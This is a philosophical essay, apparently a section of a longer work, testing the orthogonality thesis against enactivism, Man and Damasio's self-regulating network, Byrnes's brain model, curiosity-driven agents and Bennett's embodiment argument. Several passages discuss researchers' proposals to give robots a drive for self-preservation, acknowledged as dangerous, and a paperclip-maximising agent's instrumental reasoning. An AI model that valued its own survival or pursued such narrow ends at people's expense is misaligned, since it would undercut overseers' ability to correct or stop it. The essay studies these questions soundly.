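
Enactivists hold that a mind is something a living body does by dealing with its surroundings, and that we can't understand it as a program running on a body. The enactivists Evan Thompson, a philosopher, and Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, trace value to living things' need to keep rebuilding themselves. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is good for it because it will fall apart if it runs out of energy. In a world without life, sugar would be neither good nor bad. In 2005 Di Paolo added that a system must not only stay alive but also detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and respond. Otherwise conditions would be either fatal or harmless to it, with no degrees in between.

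*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly denies that anything without a self-sustaining body is autonomous. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) endorses an argument by Nasuto and Bishop, critics of "tin-can robotics", that better sensors or programs could never give a robot what it lacks, a "metabolically grounded investment in existence". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar argument about language models. They produce text for other people and get their goals from users' prompts, so the paper concludes that they have no goals of their own and no motive to dominate anyone. (A system that takes its goals from whatever someone types hardly helps the content claim, though.)

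If all value comes from self-maintenance, perhaps every agent that values anything must value its own survival, which would make the content claim true. But many living things give up their lives. Most female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die around when the eggs hatch. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and people have starved to death on hunger strikes.

Damasio and Damasio (2015), in *Exploring the Concept of Homeostasis and Considering its Implications for Economics*, explain how a system that evolved to preserve life can produce such choices. When the body is short of water, the kidneys slow down automatically. Feelings such as thirst make regulation more flexible, because a thirsty creature can look for water in new ways. But this flexibility also lets people make choices that "counter the main homeostatic goals". They also think that the arts, moral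 beliefs and systems of justice probably began as responses to the needs of life and later became largely independent of them. A cause that someone dies for could have developed in the same way.

A defender could say that the octopus maintains her lineage rather than herself. But that replaces survival with a different universal end, and it wouldn't explain a hunger striker who has no children. Di Paolo and his colleagues answer instead that habits and social identities can also sustain themselves and bring their own standards of better and worse. A smoker's habit keeps itself going by making her want the next cigarette, and a hunger striker may preserve her identity as a member of a movement at the cost of her body. This explains the cases well, but a habit of collecting stamps could sustain itself too. The more broadly we define self-maintenance, the less we can infer from it about what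 an agent must want.

Even on the narrower notion, an agent could have other ends. A robot that has to find its own electricity and replace its own worn parts, and that spends the rest of its time making paperclips, would meet the enactivists' condition about as well as any machine could. It may want to survive only to make more paperclips, as Bostrom would expect. If it had to value survival for its own sake, that would support the partial-content claim but would not rule out making paperclips as another end.

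Many machines also pursue tasks effectively without a metabolism. Stockfish wins at chess, the humanoid robot with many reward functions walks and crouches on request, and language models carry out open-ended instructions. Enactivists can reply that these systems don't really have goals because nothing is at stake for them, as when Stockfish loses a game and is no worse off.

That reply changes the subject from effective agency to what it takes to have a goal. If having a goal requires something to be at stake, machines like Stockfish have no goals by definition, but that doesn't limit what they can do. If it only requires reaching similar outcomes from different starting points, as Armstrong suggests, then machines without metabolism already have goals. Enactivists may still be right about which systems understand anything, which is the main subject of *From Maps to Metabolism*. But to challenge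 the orthogonality thesis, they would need to show that a system with nothing at stake is less capable.

### A network with something at stake

Damasio and the neuroscientist Kingson Man have tried to show that having something at stake makes a machine more capable. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that this leaves open "whose goals?" They recommend that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they would build robots that can sense threats to their own existence, and they expect such robots to need feelings to guide them. They suggest making the robots partly out of soft materials.

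Di Paolo had already simulated a robot that regulated itself. It moved towards lights, and the connections in its neural network changed whenever its neurons' activity left a set range. In 2000 he reported that when he swapped its left and right light sensors, it at first moved away from the lights, but changes in its network eventually brought it back to approaching them. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, complain that earlier systems of this sort merely kept some arbitrary number within a range the designer had labelled "homeostatic". The systems' mistakes did not damage their ability to operate.

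Man and colleagues therefore designed a network whose ability to learn depended on what it classified. It classified images of handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, started at 0.005. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, it could accept or reject the current digit, much as an animal might eat or refuse a berry. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate by a fixed step, and accepting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. To decide, the network simulated learning from its recent examples at both the current rate and the changed one, and it accepted the digit if the changed rate led to better accuracy.

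To make this world unpredictable, the experimenters repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every 0 was labelled a 9 and every 9 a 0. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse, and the gap stayed small up to about ten swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The self-regulating network also had the best average accuracy when stable and unstable periods alternated, although it was slow to lower its learning rate after an unstable period ended. Man and colleagues found similar results with pictures of clothing.

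They attribute the advantage to the network's having "skin in the game", since a network that misidentifies a digit may also mispredict what the digit will do to it. But in their pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the network's own label for it, even when that label is wrong. If the network takes a 3 for an 8 and accepts the digit, its learning rate rises as it predicted, so the mistake doesn't cause the harm they describe. The method then amounts to trying small changes to the learning rate and keeping those that help. They also didn't compare it with Adam, a standard training method that adjusts its own step sizes, so the benefit may have come from a well-chosen learning rate and not from vulnerability.

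The network also doesn't preserve itself in any strong sense. No learning rate counts as death for it, and a change counts as an improvement only if it increases accuracy on labels that someone else supplied. Its self-regulation is a means to classifying images. The ordinary network, which had nothing at stake, classified images better in a stable world, which is evidence against the idea that competence always requires vulnerability. So the experiment doesn't support the content claim, and it supports the partial-content claim only weakly, since at most it shows that self-regulation helps when the world changes very quickly.

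Man and colleagues also recognize that robots with a strong drive to preserve themselves could be dangerous. Following the 2019 paper, they propose giving such machines more feelings, so that the machines can understand the self-interest of others and have empathy. They evidently don't expect a machine that cares about itself to care about anyone else unless its designers add these further feelings.

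### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a different reason to expect some built-in drives. He thinks an agent may need them to learn. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. It produces nothing useful at first and acquires its knowledge and skills over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brain stem, consists of circuits that evolution has specified in detail. These circuits run reflexes and send the learning subsystem its rewards.

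In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from an inborn reward function. His example is MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward function always returned 0, it would produce random outputs forever and wouldn't start fighting for justice.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses his framework to compare people with squirrels. The learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, but their steering subsystems direct them towards different things. A human baby pays attention to faces and voices, and a young squirrel to acorns, so people learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. This suggests that similar learning machinery can serve quite different ends. It can't show that a mind as capable as ours could have a squirrel's ends, since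 squirrels are much less intelligent than we are.

Evidence about brain cells narrows this gap a little. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the mouse brain. The learning regions contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, arranged in repeating units. The hypothalamus and brain stem have far more types for their size, as one would expect if they held hundreds of specialised circuits. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells there can cause thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

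Chen and Macosko also say that the human cortex has doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's over about six million years, mainly by adding copies of the same units. If that is right, evolution could greatly increase our capacity to learn without a matching change in our drives. This makes it more plausible that learning capacity and drives can vary separately, although people and chimpanzees still share many drives.

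Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains specialised modules that evolved to solve particular problems. If they are right, a brain's inborn interests and its ways of thinking may be harder to separate than Byrnes supposes.

Byrnes's framework also suggests an answer to Sutskever's puzzle about how genes could make people care about something as abstract as social standing. He proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, and that each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Asterisk illustrates this with laughter. A baby laughs when tickled because her steering subsystem detects a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. A Thought Assessor gradually learns which thoughts and situations come before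 laughter, so as an adult she can laugh at a joke whose subject didn't exist when her genes evolved.

According to the essay, nobody has validated the details. But if something like this happens, an inborn signal can become attached to almost any concept that reliably predicts it, so people can come to care about far more things than the number of inborn signals would suggest.

Byrnes sorts drives into three categories by whether an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as ours, would need them.

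| Drives | Examples | What Byrnes expects in such machines |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Perhaps curiosity, and a tendency to attend to things such as people, language or technology | Present, because the machines wouldn't work without them |
| Other human drives | Affection, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Absent unless someone works out how to add them |
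| Anything else a designer might add | A drive to increase a company's bank balance or invent a better solar cell | Present by default, because they are the obvious drives to add |

He argues that intelligence doesn't require the usual human drives, and points to people who lack some of them, such as capable sociopaths and a woman whom researchers call S.M. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she handled snakes in a pet shop and walked through a haunted house without showing fear. She was a mother of three who could manage daily life, but she had also been in several dangerous situations, perhaps because she had no fear to keep her away from them.

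S.M.'s case comes close to the selective removal that a test of human-like emotions requires, since she lost most of her fear but kept her other feelings and general abilities. But in 2013 the same researchers found that she still panicked when she breathed air with extra carbon dioxide.

Byrnes's first category is probably the best support for the partial-content claim, because it consists of drives that an agent might be unable to learn without. But it gives little reason to expect that intelligence will bring human values with it. Byrnes thinks that designers who follow the easiest path will combine the drives that learning requires with others they invent, and that the machines will have motives unlike those of any person or animal.

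### Whether learning requires curiosity

Researchers learned how useful curiosity can be from Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. To earn any points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never does this. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing system did as well as people at many Atari games but scored zero at this one. Like the untrained agent in the corridor, it had nothing to learn from until it happened to reach a reward.

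One solution is to reward the agent for encountering things it can't yet predict. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent in Super Mario Bros. only for its own prediction errors, and it learned to get through about 30% of the first level. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Pathak and colleagues tried the method in 54 environments, again without rewards from the games, and the agents' scores often rose anyway. In many games they learned to stay alive as a means of seeing something new, because dying sent them back to an opening scene they already knew well.

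The same experiments showed that curiosity can go wrong. When the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent flip through random images, the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal. An agent rewarded for surprise can always get more of it from random noise. Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and two other colleagues used a measure of novelty that is less vulnerable to this problem. They combined it with the game's own rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, and their agent beat the average human score.

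These agents had novelty as a final goal, but exploration can be part of how an agent chooses actions without being one of its final goals. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published Go-Explore, a system that keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. It averaged more than 40,000 points at Montezuma's Revenge, several times what the curious agent scored. Go-Explore favours places it has seldom visited when choosing where to return, but it receives no reward for novelty.

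Two results from 2025 also suggest that curiosity is useful but not always necessary. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their system Dreamer was the first to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer had no separate reward for novelty, although its training encouraged it to vary its actions. It also earned a point for each of 12 steps towards a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, and these points may have partly substituted for curiosity. Runpeng Dai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to the reinforcement learning of language models, rewarding answers the model was uncertain about. The models could already do mathematics without the bonus, but it improved their results on a difficult mathematics competition by about three percentage points.

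Byrnes himself thinks an agent may need an inborn curiosity only early in its training. Once it knows enough, it can seek out new information because this helps with whatever else it wants. Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips has ten hours left and two machines, one that makes 10 paperclips an hour and an untried one that is equally likely to make 14 an hour or 4. If it tries the second machine for an hour and then uses whichever is faster, it will make 117 paperclips on average, compared with 100 if it uses only the first.

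If the agent never tries the new machine, it will end up with 100 paperclips. If it tries the machine for an hour, there is a 50% chance that it will find it better and end up with 140. Otherwise, it will make 4 paperclips in that hour, switch back and end up with 94. The average is 117, so the agent should try the new machine, although it expects only 9 paperclips in the first hour. With just one hour left, it shouldn't try it. An agent that wanted novelty for its own sake might try the machine even then.

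This calculation only works for an agent that already knows what machines are and roughly how good an untried one might be. A system that starts out knowing nothing can't work out that exploring would pay off, so Byrnes thinks it needs a push to explore. He also doubts that curiosity alone would lead it in a useful direction, since it might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Humans seem to be born with a tendency to look at faces, and he suspects that an artificial system would need something similar, again perhaps only at first.

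A system can also learn without wanting to learn. During its initial training, a language model changes a little whenever it mispredicts the next word, but it doesn't choose what to read to improve its predictions. The people who assemble its training text make that choice, which plays much the same role as a child's inborn interest in speech.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the partial-content claim. An agent that has to learn about a complicated world without hints probably needs something that makes it explore, and a drive for novelty is one good option. But a designer could remove the drive after training, or copy what the agent has learned into a system that never had it. If Byrnes is right, the resulting agent could be highly effective and care about nothing except solar cells. Jin and colleagues' explorer is a simple example, since it dropped its temporary goals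 as soon as it received the reward function for its real task.

### Bodies that favour some goals

Intelligence might also depend on the kind of body an agent has. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) concludes that cognitive science supports the importance of the body well, but that having a body is a more contested requirement for general intelligence than being able to reason about causes. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, tries to refute the thesis. He argues that intelligence depends on embodiment and that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent.

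Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, begins his argument with the hardware. He writes software as f₁, the machine that interprets it as f₂ and the environment in which it succeeds or fails as f₃. The software's performance is then f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can say how intelligent f₁ is without also knowing f₂. For example, if someone crossed the wires of the agent in the corridor, its decision to go right would take it left. Bennett calls treating software as a mind separate from its hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland.

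Bennett's main example is AIXI, the ideal agent that Armstrong used to support the thesis. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which for AIXI is set by the choice of universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program.

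For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because it changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant. The choice matters more for an agent that acts, because its beliefs affect what evidence it will see. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices of machine can make AIXI behave very badly.

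Suppose that AIXI earns 0.1 per step by standing still. With a badly chosen machine, it might start out 99.9% sure that moving would end all future reward, and give only 0.1% probability to the truth, which is that moving earns 1 per step. The expected reward for moving is then 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 per step, so AIXI stands still, and nothing it sees while standing still can correct its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce this problem. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it would eventually try moving.

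Leike and Hutter also examined a standard for AIXI called Pareto optimality. A policy meets this standard if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They showed that every policy meets it when the environments include everything a computer could simulate.

The first step of Bennett's argument is therefore sound, at least for AIXI. But AIXI has the same goal whether its machine is good or bad. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) defines AIXI as maximising its total future reward, and AIXI receives the rewards as part of its input. Changing the machine changes what AIXI believes about how to get them. So this step shows that competence depends on the interpreter, but not yet that goals do.

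The connection with goals has to come from the claim that bodies are biased, meaning that they suit some tasks better than others. A seal's body is good for catching fish and bad for climbing cliffs, and a goat's is the reverse. A goat with a seal's goals would be incompetent. So for a given body, an agent's ability depends on what it is trying to do.

But each of the two goals has a body that suits it, and Bostrom's thesis requires only this, because it is about which agents are possible. It doesn't require that a particular agent could swap its goals for any others and do just as well. Bennett even remarks that every body can be optimal if we choose the right goal. In the original abstract of his paper, he says he refutes the "strong" thesis that intelligence and goals are independent. A later version drops the word "strong", but the original wording fits his argument better.

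Arbital's version of the thesis also allows for limits of this kind, since it covers only goals that an agent can feasibly work towards. A machine without hands might be unable to bend wire into paperclips, whether it wanted them for their own sake or because aliens were paying for each one. To refute this version, Bennett would need an example of a body with which an agent could make paperclips for money but not for their own sake.

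In his survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett connects bodies with goals more directly. He treats a system's purpose as what it does, and says that a body implies a set of goals and subgoals. By this definition, a system's body always fits its purpose, but no system can fail at its purpose. A broken clock's purpose would be to show the wrong time, and Elliot's would have been to go bankrupt. To say that Elliot's injury made him worse at getting what he wanted, we need to define what he wanted separately from what he did.

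Bennett's own mathematics also lets goals vary freely. In the 2023 paper, a task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and he says the choice of correct outputs is arbitrary. He assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because favouring some would build a value judgement about goals into the environment. He then argues that, for a fixed body, the best way to learn is to choose the "weakest" policy, the one that rules out as little as possible while still fitting the examples.

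Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy led to 110–500% better generalisation than choosing the simplest. As in the corridor, the same learning rule applies whichever outputs someone marks as correct.

Even if Bennett is right that every body favours some goals, it doesn't follow that there is any goal they all favour. His examples suggest there isn't, since different bodies favour different goals. His argument therefore doesn't support the content claim, or even the partial-content claim. It does give a designer a reason to match a machine's body to its task.

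The needs that all bodies share don't have to be final goals. Anything physical needs energy and eventually wears out, so nearly every agent has a use for fuel and repairs, but it need not want them for their own sake. Designers can also meet many of these needs from outside, as the owner of a chess computer does by plugging it in. Byrnes makes a similar reply to people who say that intelligence needs a body. He doubts that it needs a whole one, and mentions Christopher Nolan (not the film director), who became an acclaimed writer despite lifelong quadriplegia. If bodies or hormones do turn out to matter, Byrnes thinks engineers could give a machine a robot body or simulate the hormones. They would still have to decide what to put in its reward function.
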